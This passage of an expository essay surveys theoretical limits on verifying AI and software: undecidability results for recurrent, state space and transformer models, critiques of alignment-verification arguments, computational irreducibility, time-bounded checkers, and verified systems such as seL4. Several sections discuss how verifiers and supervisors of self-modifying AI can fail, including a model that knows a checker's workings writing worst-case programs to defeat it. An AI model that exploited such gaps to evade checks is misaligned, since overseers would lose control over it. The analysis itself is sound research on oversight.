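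No test would find that text, but nobody could send it either, so the theorem is a weaker warning about deployed models than it may seem. It also assumes that each position attends only to the one position with the highest score, while real transformers usually take weighted averages. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the corresponding question for weighted averages with fixed precision to future work, and say the evidence is mixed on whether training produces such compact transformers. They also cite a 2026 result by Sälzer and others that verification is undecidable for transformers with weighted averages if the precision has no fixed limit.

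### Networks that keep a running summary

Recurrent networks and state space models read a text one token at a time and update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each token. If those numbers can have any number of digits, even a short list can store unlimited information, and no algorithm can determine in general whether the network accepts at least one text.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every state space model, whether there is a text that the model accepts. Their proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. Its halting problem is undecidable, as it is for ordinary programs. They build a state space model that reads a supposed record of the machine's run, keeps both counters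 in its hidden state, and accepts only if the record is correct and ends in the machine's final state. The model therefore accepts some text exactly when the machine halts. It always finishes reading a text, but a search for one that it accepts may never end. The result still holds if the number of bits used to store each value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, because a counter that has reached a million needs only 20 bits.

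Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, found much the same for recurrent ReLU networks that predict the next token. No algorithm can determine for every pair of these networks whether they assign the same probability to every text, so it may be impossible to confirm that a compressed network still behaves like the original. Nor can any algorithm always find a network's most probable text, unless the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1, and even then that text may be longer than any computable bound.

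The question becomes decidable again if we either cap the length of the text, which leaves finitely many texts to try, or fix the number of bits, as real hardware does. A hidden state of D numbers with k bits each can take at most 2^(kD) values, so the network has finitely many states. If it accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer tokens than there are states, because a longer text would return the network to an earlier state and the tokens in between could be cut. A network with a hidden state of 100 16-bit numbers has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸¹.

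When text length is capped, the problem's difficulty depends on how one measures the size of its description. A cap of a million tokens takes only seven digits to write, so a short description can allow very long texts. The problem looks much harder if the size includes only the digits of the cap than if it includes the full length. The table gives results for both cases. PSPACE contains the problems that a polynomial amount of memory can solve, and NEXPTIME is like NP except that checking a certificate may take exponential time. NP lies within PSPACE, PSPACE within NEXPTIME, and NEXPTIME within EXPSPACE.

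| Network | Limits | Does it accept any input? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, one pass | Inputs within a region | NP-complete |
| State space model | None | Undecidable |
| State space model | Capped length, counted in full | NP-complete |
| State space model | Capped length, counted in digits | At least as hard as PSPACE, within NEXPTIME |
| State space model | Constant number of bits | PSPACE-complete |
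| Transformer, one position attended to | Fixed precision, any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Capped length, counted in digits | NEXPTIME-complete |

The results for state space models come from Alsmann and Lange and apply to the common type in which each token rescales every number in the hidden state separately. The last row comes from *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024). The hardness result in that row applies to classes of transformers rich enough to make the uncapped problem undecidable.

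### Loops and external memory

Feeding a network's output back in as its next input can make even a very small network hard to predict. Bournez and colleagues study a ReLU network, at most four units wide, that repeatedly turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones. They ask whether some starting point in one region ever leads to another region. If the number of rounds is limited, the problem is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when it is written in binary. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable.

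The network can do this because it stores a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number. In base 4, it writes 1 for a zero on the tape and 3 for a one, and it moves along the tape by multiplying by 4 and removing the leading digit. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits, so they don't represent a tape. A verifier has to consider those numbers too, so the network uses its fourth number as a flag that is set as soon as a run reads an invalid digit and stays set. Multiplying by 4 also magnifies small differences between inputs. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks that cannot magnify differences avoid the two harder levels, but this is still an open problem.

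Agents have a similar loop, plus memory outside the model. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning first. On very long inputs, its representation of positions starts to repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so it loses information it needs. Many earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine avoided this problem by using a different transformer for each maximum length.

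An agent can compute things that the single transformer cannot, because it works in repeated rounds and has a memory that can grow as long as the task requires. In the construction by Qiao and colleagues, one transformer decides whether to continue, another works out the next step, and simple tools read from the memory and write the result back. Each round carries out one step of a Turing machine. Such agents are Turing complete, meaning that for every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that computes the same thing. The tools are the same for every machine and do none of the difficult computation.

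The proof concerns purpose-built agents, not trained ones, but working in steps also helps in practice. Qiao and colleagues gave language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The model GLM4.5-air solved 73% of them in a single response and 83% as an agent that did one operation at a time. On the longest expressions, the agent was ahead by 35 percentage points. On short ones, it sometimes did the same or worse, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

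Rice's theorem applies to these agents as a class because they can run any program. A fixed context window, which limits how many tokens a model can take into account at once, removes this problem if the model has no other memory, because the model then has only finitely many possible contexts. If it also chooses tokens without randomness, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier context and repeat itself forever, and an algorithm could detect both. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that deployed language models with fixed windows and finite precision are not Turing complete in the strict sense, and relies on NP-hardness for them instead. An agent that saves notes to a file can keep information beyond its window, though its disk is also finite.

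Finite does not mean checkable, however. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. A short proof can sometimes cover all of them. For example, a model that has no means of paying anyone will not make a payment on any input. But when the property depends on the details of the weights, the hardness results give no reason to expect a shortcut.

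### A trilemma about alignment

Agarwal uses some of these results to argue that no verifier for AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. Alignment here means behaving acceptably on every possible input, and tractable means running in time polynomial in the number of parameters. The computational part of the argument rests on NP-hardness for ReLU networks and on Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. The statistical part is that a fast verifier can query the system on only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them. Agarwal presents these as independent obstacles and claims that the statistical one would remain even if P equaled NP.

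The computational part proves the trilemma for ReLU networks, assuming P ≠ NP. The statistical part has a serious gap. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input, but the proof assumes the verifier can only run the system and look at its answers. A verifier that can read the weights may distinguish two systems that give identical answers to every query it makes.

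Agarwal's main example is a system with one parameter, θ, that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that never queries that interval can't tell them apart. But a verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and extremely fast.

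Even a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, works well here if the tester knows the limit. One query at x = 0.05 returns 1 for the system with θ = 0.04 and 0 for the one with θ = 0.06. If the tester approves only systems that return 1, the only mistake is rejecting a system with θ of exactly 0.05. Agarwal derives a much larger error, where a sound verifier with n queries rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But in that proof, Agarwal sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the queries, in the middle of the widest gap between queries.

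The claim of independence is also false. If P equaled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could determine exactly whether a ReLU network met a linear specification on a bounded region. The algorithm would work from the network's weights, so the number of queries would not matter.

Agarwal also reports an experiment as confirmation. A network with two inputs and 32 hidden units was trained to keep its output at 0.5 or higher on a square region, and a fast, sound method was then used to try to prove that it did. The method, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, succeeded for boxes covering up to 49% of the square but not for the whole square. This result is little evidence about queries, because the method doesn't make any. The proof for the whole square failed either because the ranges were too loose or because the network's output fell below 0.5 somewhere. An exact check could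 have determined which, since the 32 hidden units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each.

The statistical part applies to people without access to the weights, such as most customers of AI companies. They can't compare θ with anything, and a language model is too complicated for them to know where to look for the boundary. For developers, the obstacle is computational, and better algorithms or networks designed for easier checking can reduce it.

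### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about a network's weights applies only until the weights change. A program that prints one more digit of π each night keeps changing its behavior, yet it can have a lasting certificate. This refutes Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can have one, so the argument must contain a mistake.

Gumbau Mezquita starts from an update rule, which turns each program into its successor, and proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its successor has the same safety status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, applied here to the property of keeping the same status after the update. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program's successor will be safe, even if we know that the program itself is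 safe.

That doesn't follow, as the paper's own example of such a rule shows. In the example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input, and the update produces a successor that halts on no input except possibly 0, so no successor is safe. An algorithm that always answers "no" therefore correctly predicts whether a safe program's successor will be safe. The only undecidable part is whether the current program is safe, which the conclusion assumes we already know.

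The weaker claim that some update rules are unpredictable even from a safe starting point is true. Suppose the update runs the current program on input 0, treats the result e as the number of another program, and creates a successor that first runs program e on input e and then returns 0. A program that always returns e is safe because it halts on every input. Its successor is safe only if program e halts on input e, which no algorithm can determine for every e. Other update rules, like the π program's, are easy to predict, so a claim about a particular AI system must be based on how that system changes.

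Gumbau Mezquita also rejects the reply that real computers are finite, arguing that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine which statements hold in all finite structures. But his theorem applies only when the structures can be of any finite size. A system that has to fit on a given set of computers can take only finitely many forms, so the question becomes decidable again, though only in principle, like checking 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

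The paper also objects to supervision by a second AI system, arguing that a supervisor able to check a general AI system would itself have to be one, and would then need its own supervisor. This is a difficulty for a supervisor that must judge every system correctly. But a sound verifier that may answer "unknown" can be far simpler than the systems it examines, because it can withhold approval from any system it can't analyze.

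Developers can also choose the update rule. Suppose that a system can install a new version of itself only after a sound verifier has approved it, and that no version can alter or bypass the verifier. Then if the first version is safe, all later versions are too, however much their behavior changes. However, the verifier will reject some safe improvements. If each new version is a large neural network, every update poses the same hard checking problem, and the verifier might approve very few of them.

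## Systems whose behavior can only be found by running them

Predicting what a system will do with one input is useful only if it is faster or takes fewer resources than running the system, and for some processes nothing may be faster than running them. In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their later states appreciably faster than by carrying out the steps in between. He conjectured that they are common in nature and among very simple programs.

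### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without one

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. Each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

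Under rule 90, the new value of a cell is the sum of its two neighbors, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Suppose we want to know one cell's value after a million steps. Updating every cell that could affect it takes 1 + 3 + 5 + … updates, which adds up to a million squared, or a trillion.

A much faster method jumps ahead by powers of two. After one step, each neighbor holds the sum of our cell's original value and that of the cell beyond it. The second step adds the two neighbors, so our cell's original value appears twice and cancels out, leaving the sum of the two cells two places away. By the same argument, after four steps the cell equals the sum of the two cells four places away, after eight steps those eight places away, and so on. A million is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven jumps are enough, and the answer is the sum of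 2⁷ = 128 cells of the starting row.

Rule 30 is almost as simple. It starts with 1 if the cell or its right neighbor is 1, and with 0 otherwise, then adds the left neighbor, again with 1 + 1 = 0. The "or" prevents the cancellation that made rule 90 easy to predict. Starting from a single 1, the next rows are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) saw no reasonable way to write down a distant row directly. They had the same difficulty with rule 110, which Matthew Cook had proved can carry out any computation. Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

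### What would count as irreducible

Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that Wolfram did not define irreducibility exactly. A literal requirement that every program that finds row n must first produce rows 1 to n − 1 would be too strict. A program could swap all the 0s and 1s at the start, run a correspondingly altered rule, and swap them back at the end. It would never produce the real intermediate rows, but it would not be a shortcut either.

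Zwirn and Delahaye therefore accept intermediate results that are close to the real rows. They consider only programs that find row n for every n, because the fastest program for a single n just prints a stored answer. T(n) is the time the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes to reach row n. A program counts as an approximate simulation if it writes down data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, in order, and one fixed program can convert each rₙ into row n in much less time than T(n)/n, the average time per row. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that finds all its rows is an approximate simulation.

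Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can then run faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor. Any program that finds the rows is by definition an approximate simulation, so adding a conversion after each rᵢ turns it into a genuine simulation, which must take about T(n) or longer. The conversions take only a tiny part of that time, so the original program must have taken nearly as long. The same definition and proof work for any computable function on the whole numbers.

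But the definition was too strict. For rule 30, T(n) grows like n², so a conversion would have to take much less than n steps, too few to write out a row of 2n + 1 cells. The program that swaps 0s and 1s would not count as an approximate simulation, so rule 30 would be reducible for no good reason. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) relaxed the limit to a constant multiple of the average time per row. The revision also covers functions that are hard to compute only for some n, such as one that returns 1 for even n and the values of an irreducible function for odd n.

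Neither paper proves that any particular function is irreducible. The candidates in 2011 included rule 30, rule 110, n! and 2ⁿ written in decimal. 2ⁿ is a poor candidate because repeated squaring reaches a high power without computing most of the lower ones, as Zwirn later noted for 3ⁿ. Krumm and Müller add that it is unclear how many functions meet the 2011 definition. The claim that a brain or an AI system is computationally irreducible is therefore still a conjecture.

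### A distant step and an endless future

Irreducibility, which means that a finite prediction can take as much computation as running the system, is easy to confuse with undecidability. We can always find an irreducible system's state after a million steps by running it for a million steps. Undecidability arises with questions that have no time limit, such as whether a program will ever make a forbidden payment, and no amount of computation is enough to answer all of them.

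A process can have an undecidable future without being irreducible. For example, a program could carry out one step of another computation at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and only count in between. In a million steps it completes only 20 steps of the inner computation, so predicting its millionth state takes very little computation. But no algorithm can tell, for every inner computation, whether it will ever halt. A process may also be irreducible even though its future is decidable. Rule 30 on a ring of 100 cells has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible rows and must eventually repeat itself, so every question about its future is decidable, but finding the row after a trillion steps might still take about a trillion steps.

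### What a time limit changes

Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible, but Pérez-Acle proves a related result about checking programs. Suppose the payment assistant's programs may run for at most T steps. We can decide whether a program makes a forbidden payment in that time by running it for T steps with no access to real money. Any checker that is always right, even one that reads the code instead of running it, must spend about T steps on some program.

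The proof adds a time limit to the halting problem argument. Given a checker D, we write a program that runs D on the program's own code with the limit T. The program makes the forbidden payment if D's verdict is "permitted" and stops if it is "forbidden". Either verdict is wrong if D finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps. A checker that is always correct must therefore run for roughly T steps, apart from a factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. The program stays short as T grows, because only the number T in its code gets longer, and a billion takes ten digits to write.

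A similar result holds for programs with limited memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it has done nothing forbidden after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never do anything forbidden. Whether it ever will is therefore decidable, but an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs. It also needs more than about m bits of memory, so a checker much smaller than the programs it checks can't always be right. Krumm and Müller describe an earlier argument of this type by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who applied it to human choices and concluded that any general method for predicting what a decision-maker will decide within time T must sometimes take longer than T.

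Pérez-Acle also tried the construction on eight checkers, testing each on programs written to defeat it, with eight limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for the full T steps, one for T/2 and one for √T. One searched the code for the forbidden operation, one used the program's length, one flipped a simulated coin, and the last two always gave the same verdict. Full simulation was right at every limit because its verdict, after T + 1 steps, came too late for the program to act on it. The other seven checkers were wrong every time. At T = 1,024, for example, the T/2 checker gave its verdict after 513 steps, and the program performed the forbidden operation at step 515.

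The theorem applies to the worst case and does not limit a checker's average speed. Short tests caught nearly all the unsafe programs that Pérez-Acle generated at random. A fast checker can also be sound if it is allowed to answer "unknown". The worst case matters more when the programs come from a capable model that has information about how the checker works, because the model could use it to write a worst-case program.

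### Predicting the large scale

People rarely need every detail of a system's future. Astronomers predict the orbit of a gas planet without tracking its molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) looked for similar simplifications in all 256 elementary cellular automata.

Their method, coarse-graining, groups the cells into blocks of N and looks at the row only every N steps. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so a block's next state depends only on its current state and those of the two neighboring blocks. The blocks therefore form their own automaton, with 2^N possible states per block. The method then discards information by giving several block states the same label. This works if the labels of three neighboring blocks always determine the middle block's next label, regardless of the discarded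 details. The labels then follow a simpler rule whose predictions are exact. Running the original rule for N × t steps and labeling the result gives the same row as labeling the starting row and running the simpler rule for t steps.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbors are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbor is 1. Divide the cells into blocks of three, and call a block "full" if it is 111. Three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, so a block is full after three steps exactly when it and both neighboring blocks were full at the start. The full blocks therefore follow rule 128, with one coarse step for every three steps of rule 146. Under rule 128, a solid region loses one cell at each end per step. We can tell at once that an isolated stretch of 100 full blocks will have none left after 50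 coarse steps, or 150 steps of rule 146. Changing a cell elsewhere may alter the random-looking pattern over an ever larger area, but the prediction holds as long as the change does not affect which blocks are full at the start.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or 0 and 1 exchanged. They could not say whether these rules have no coarse version or whether the search was too small. With two labels, the number of nontrivial labelings grows from 14 for blocks of two cells to 65,534 for blocks of four.

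The figure of 240 overstates how predictable the automata are. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, so if we label that block 1 and all others 0, the 1s vanish and never return. This prediction is correct but nearly useless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. Another coarse version of rule 110 keeps 63 of the 64 states of a six-cell block, so it leaves out very little. The coarse version of rule 146 is much more informative, but nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible.

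A system that can carry out any computation may still have features that are predictable forever. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) gives an example, an automaton with 14 states per cell that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its designers left part of its rule table open. If the gaps are filled in a particular way, the automaton has a coarse version with four labels, whose labels never change. They track three kinds of lasting structure and ignore everything else. The paper uses "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, but the construction does not depend on that.

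Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. Much of their numerical evidence consists of blocks that never appear, as with rule 110, so the available predictions may not be the ones anybody wants. An observer can choose only among the labelings that work. Pérez-Acle similarly proves that a simplified description can separate permitted programs from forbidden ones only if no permitted program has the same description as a forbidden one.

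### One answer and a month of work

Irreducibility hardly matters for a single answer from a neural network, because the full computation is quick even if no shortcut exists. A typical language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. With 100 billion weights, that comes to 200 billion operations per token, which modern chips can do in a small fraction of a second. A guarantee about all inputs is difficult because there are so many of them. If there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, computing each answer faster would barely help.

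Long tasks are different because much of what an assistant reads along the way is a reaction to what it did before. Handling a month of invoices, for example, may take thousands of steps. To predict the assistant's behavior, a tester would have to simulate everyone it deals with, such as the bank and the landlord, as well as the assistant itself. The tester can copy the weights exactly but has to guess what the landlord will write. This problem is mainly a lack of information, and it would remain even if there were a faster way to compute the assistant's output than running it. If the assistant also writes and runs programs, the time-limit theorem applies to any checker that must evaluate them.

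In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) argues that some questions about an autonomous agent's future are undecidable, because the agent can simulate any computer program by using its environment as memory. Azadi counts an agent as autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its current input, generates actions from its own internal logic, and can both sense and change its environment.

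A thermostat with a timer and a record of yesterday's temperatures meets all three conditions. In a simplified room with finitely many possible temperatures, the two have finitely many joint states, so every question about their future is decidable. Azadi's proof excludes such cases by also assuming that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals and that the environment provides unlimited storage. Those assumptions make the conclusion unsurprising, but it follows from the agent's computing power, not its autonomy. Qiao and colleagues showed, without assuming autonomy, that agents with growing memory can run any program.

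The paper's next step, from undecidability to irreducibility, also fails. The program that only counts between steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 has an undecidable future, but predicting it takes little computation. The definition of irreducibility is also flawed, because it requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. The code of the process is itself such a program, and its length stays the same however long the process runs. No long-running process can therefore meet the definition, including rule 110, which Azadi uses as an example. Azadi grants that the framework often assumes unlimited resources and denies that AI systems can be genuinely autonomous. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a deployed agent is unpredictable.

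### Predicting what training will produce

Training changes a network's weights in a long series of small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. Nobody knows how to compute the final weights of a large network without doing the training, although nobody has proved it impossible. However, developers can often predict the pretraining loss, a coarse measure of the result, before training.

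Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Developers measure the loss on text the model has not seen by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 1/8, the loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

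Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate the loss to the amount of computation and data. If the loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A loss of 2.00 would fall to 1.78, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 1.59. Developers can fit such a curve to small runs and estimate the loss of a large one without knowing any of its weights.

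These regularities are useful but much less reliable than the coarse version of rule 146, which holds for every starting row. A curve fitted to one training method can be accurate for that method and fail when developers find a better one, so forecasting several years ahead also requires predicting inventions.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would be little help in predicting whether it will follow the assistant's two rules. Suppose that one token in a million comes from a situation in which the model might disclose private information. A change of 5 in its loss on those tokens would be huge, but it would change the average loss by only 0.000005. Two models with practically the same loss could therefore behave in opposite ways in that situation. Developers have to train a new model and examine it to find out whether it will keep private information from strangers.

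## Restricting programs so that their behavior can be proved

Engineers who need a proof about a program usually pick a class of programs that a machine can check, accept only programs in that class, and ask for other programs to be rewritten. By Rice's theorem, no checker can accept exactly the programs that behave well, so a sound checker must reject some good ones. This is often a small loss. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, the payment assistant's owner needs the programs that pay the rent and the electricity bill, but not one that first searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

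### Types, loops and attached proofs

Most programmers know this trade-off from type systems. A type is a kind of value, such as "number" or "text", and a type checker confirms before a program runs that every operation will receive values of a kind it can handle. It does not work out which branches will run. Where a number is required, it therefore refuses

if 2 + 2 = 4 then 5 else "five"

although the result would always be 5.

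Programmers can also use types to enforce rules of their own. Suppose the function that contacts the bank accepts only values of the type ApprovedPayment, and only one other function, which checks and updates the daily total, can create them. Every program that passes the type checker then sends its payments through the checking function, however long and confusing the rest of the code is. This works only if the language doesn't let code bypass its types.

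Some languages accept only programs that terminate. The simplest allow a loop only if the number of passes is fixed before it starts. Rocq and Agda, which people use to write and check mathematical proofs, let a function call itself, but only on an argument that is smaller in a sense the checker can confirm. If a function terminates for a reason the checker can't recognize, the programmer has to supply a proof.

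A programming language that allows only terminating programs always leaves out some terminating programs. Suppose we number all its programs that take a whole number and return a whole number, and let I(e, n) be the result of program e on input n. An interpreter that computes I always terminates, but the language cannot express it. If it could, the language could also express the program G(n) = I(n, n) + 1. G would have a number, g, and G(g) would equal I(g, g) + 1. But I(g, g) is G(g), so G(g) would equal G(g) + 1, which is impossible.

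The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, places a similar restriction on small programs loaded into it, for example to filter network traffic. These programs are written in a language called eBPF. An error in one could crash the machine or expose its memory, so a verifier checks each program before the kernel runs it. The verifier follows the possible paths through the code and tracks which values each variable can take. It accepts the program only if every memory access stays within bounds and every path ends before the verifier has examined a million instructions. Until 2019 it rejected all loops. It still rejects a loop that reads all of a packet's headers if it cannot find a limit on the number of passes, even though packets are finite. The programmer can fix this by making the loop stop after a set number of headers, such as eight.

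The eBPF verifier is itself thousands of lines of C, and a mistake in it can lead it to approve unsafe programs. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul took control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account, using a program that the verifier should have rejected. The verifier had miscalculated a range of values and therefore approved the program.

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in 1996, a program's author does the hard work of proving that the program obeys the host's rules, and attaches the proof to the program. The host works out from the code what must be true for the program to be safe and checks that the proof establishes it, so it doesn't have to trust the author or the tool that found the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, the host refuses it unless the proof still shows that it is safe. The host also refuses safe programs that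 come without a proof, which for a long time meant nearly all of them, because proofs took so much work to write.

### A proof that a loop ends

Suppose a program has to schedule payments for a list of bills, all in whole dollars, with no payment over $500. On each pass of its loop, it takes one bill off the list. If the bill is at most $500, the program schedules it. Otherwise, it puts back two smaller bills that add up to the same amount. The loop ends when the list is empty.

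It isn't obvious that this ever happens, because the list grows whenever the program splits a bill. The total amount on the list doesn't settle the matter either, since splitting leaves it unchanged. But consider the quantity

Q = 2 × (total dollars on the list) − (number of bills on the list).

Splitting a bill adds one bill and doesn't change the total, so Q falls by 1. Scheduling a bill of n dollars lowers Q by 2n − 1, which is at least 1. Every bill is at least $1, so there are never more bills than dollars, and Q cannot be negative. Since Q is a whole number that falls on every pass and never drops below zero, the loop must end. For a single bill of $1,200, Q starts at 2,399, so the loop takes at most 2,399 passes. If the program always splits bills in half, it takes only seven passes.

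The condition that Q cannot be negative is essential. If the program could split $501 into $501 and $0, Q would still fall by 1 each time, but it would eventually drop below zero, and the loop could run forever.

Every loop that always ends has a quantity like Q, because the number of remaining passes can serve as that quantity. No algorithm can prove termination for every such loop, so termination tools search for fairly simple quantities and stop without a proof if none works.

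Language models are good at predicting whether a program terminates. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from a yearly contest for verification tools. Models earned two points for correctly answering "terminates", with no proof required, and lost 32 for answering it wrongly. They earned one point for correctly answering "doesn't terminate", but only if they also described an infinite run precisely enough for a separate tool to confirm it. Each model answered ten times per program, and a verdict counted only if all ten answers agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the 2025 contest, behind a specialized tool called PROTON.

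The models were much worse at proofs. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "doesn't terminate" verdicts came with a valid description of an infinite run, and none of its failures were formatting errors. The length and complexity of the programs probably explain much of the difficulty, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid description 80% of the time on 40 short programs. It succeeded 87% of the time when it had to give only the exact condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero".

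A guarantee can't rest on unproved predictions, but the contest's scoring rewards many of them because about two thirds of the programs terminate. GPT-5's confirmed verdicts settled 40.7% of the non-terminating programs and none of the terminating ones. However, these models are more than a year old, and newer ones can write far longer proofs.

### What a full proof covers and costs

The best-known proof about a complete program concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or reads beyond the end of an array, and every call to it terminates. The team wrote the proof by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked each step.

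Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also designed the kernel to be easier to verify. The proof covered only a version for a single processor. The kernel ignores interrupts while it runs, except at a few chosen points, and leaves device drivers and decisions about memory allocation to ordinary programs. Even so, the group counted 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 for each line of code. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years.

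seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. This includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and hardware that works as described. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. A later proof that secrets do not leak between programs leaves out leaks through timing.

The seL4 project reports no violation of the specification by verified code since 2009. It has found small defects in every kind of code the proof doesn't cover, including the startup code, and in the proof's assumptions about hardware. Its developers still test the verified code to check whether the specification describes what they wanted.

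CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Rocq over several person-years, has a similar record. They proved that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program allows, provided that the C language defines that program's behavior. The proof does not cover the assembler and linker that turn the assembly code into a runnable file. In a study that the seL4 project quotes, random tests found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler tested. About six years of processor time spent testing CompCert's development version of early 2011 found no wrong code.

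AI has greatly reduced the human work needed to write such proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that combines small language models with Isabelle's search tools. The system re-proved up to 77.6% of a test set of seL4 theorems, and experts who used it had to write 71.1% less of the proofs on average. But people had already formulated the theorems, which is a large part of the work.

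Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify the entire existing kernel xv6, a small teaching version of Unix with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs on several processors at once, includes a file system, and was not designed for verification. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of Rocq in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

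Even if both researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent less than one person-year, compared with the roughly 20 that He and colleagues give for verifying seL4. The comparison is rough because Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who could build on a published model of the processor and an existing logic for concurrent programs, and because the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof includes the startup code, the assembly code and the details of memory hardware that the seL4 proof assumes, and it exposed 11 bugs in xv6. The xv6 proof does not show that one program's secrets are safe from another, and it includes no liveness property, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy the main theorem.

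One part of the proof covers unverified programs. It shows that after any instruction such a program could execute, either the program is still confined to its own memory or the kernel has taken control. By induction, the kernel stays intact however long the program runs and whatever it computes.

The researchers still had to type 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in total, and they found the agents bad at inventing useful abstractions. For the file system, the agents reasoned about the contents of individual disk blocks and were stuck until the researchers made them define files and directories. Maintaining the proof was easier, and an agent typically repaired it in 35 minutes when the kernel's code changed.

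### Networks with a property built in

A trained network has no programmer who could rewrite it more clearly, but developers can restrict its form before training so that it has a given property whatever weights the training finds.

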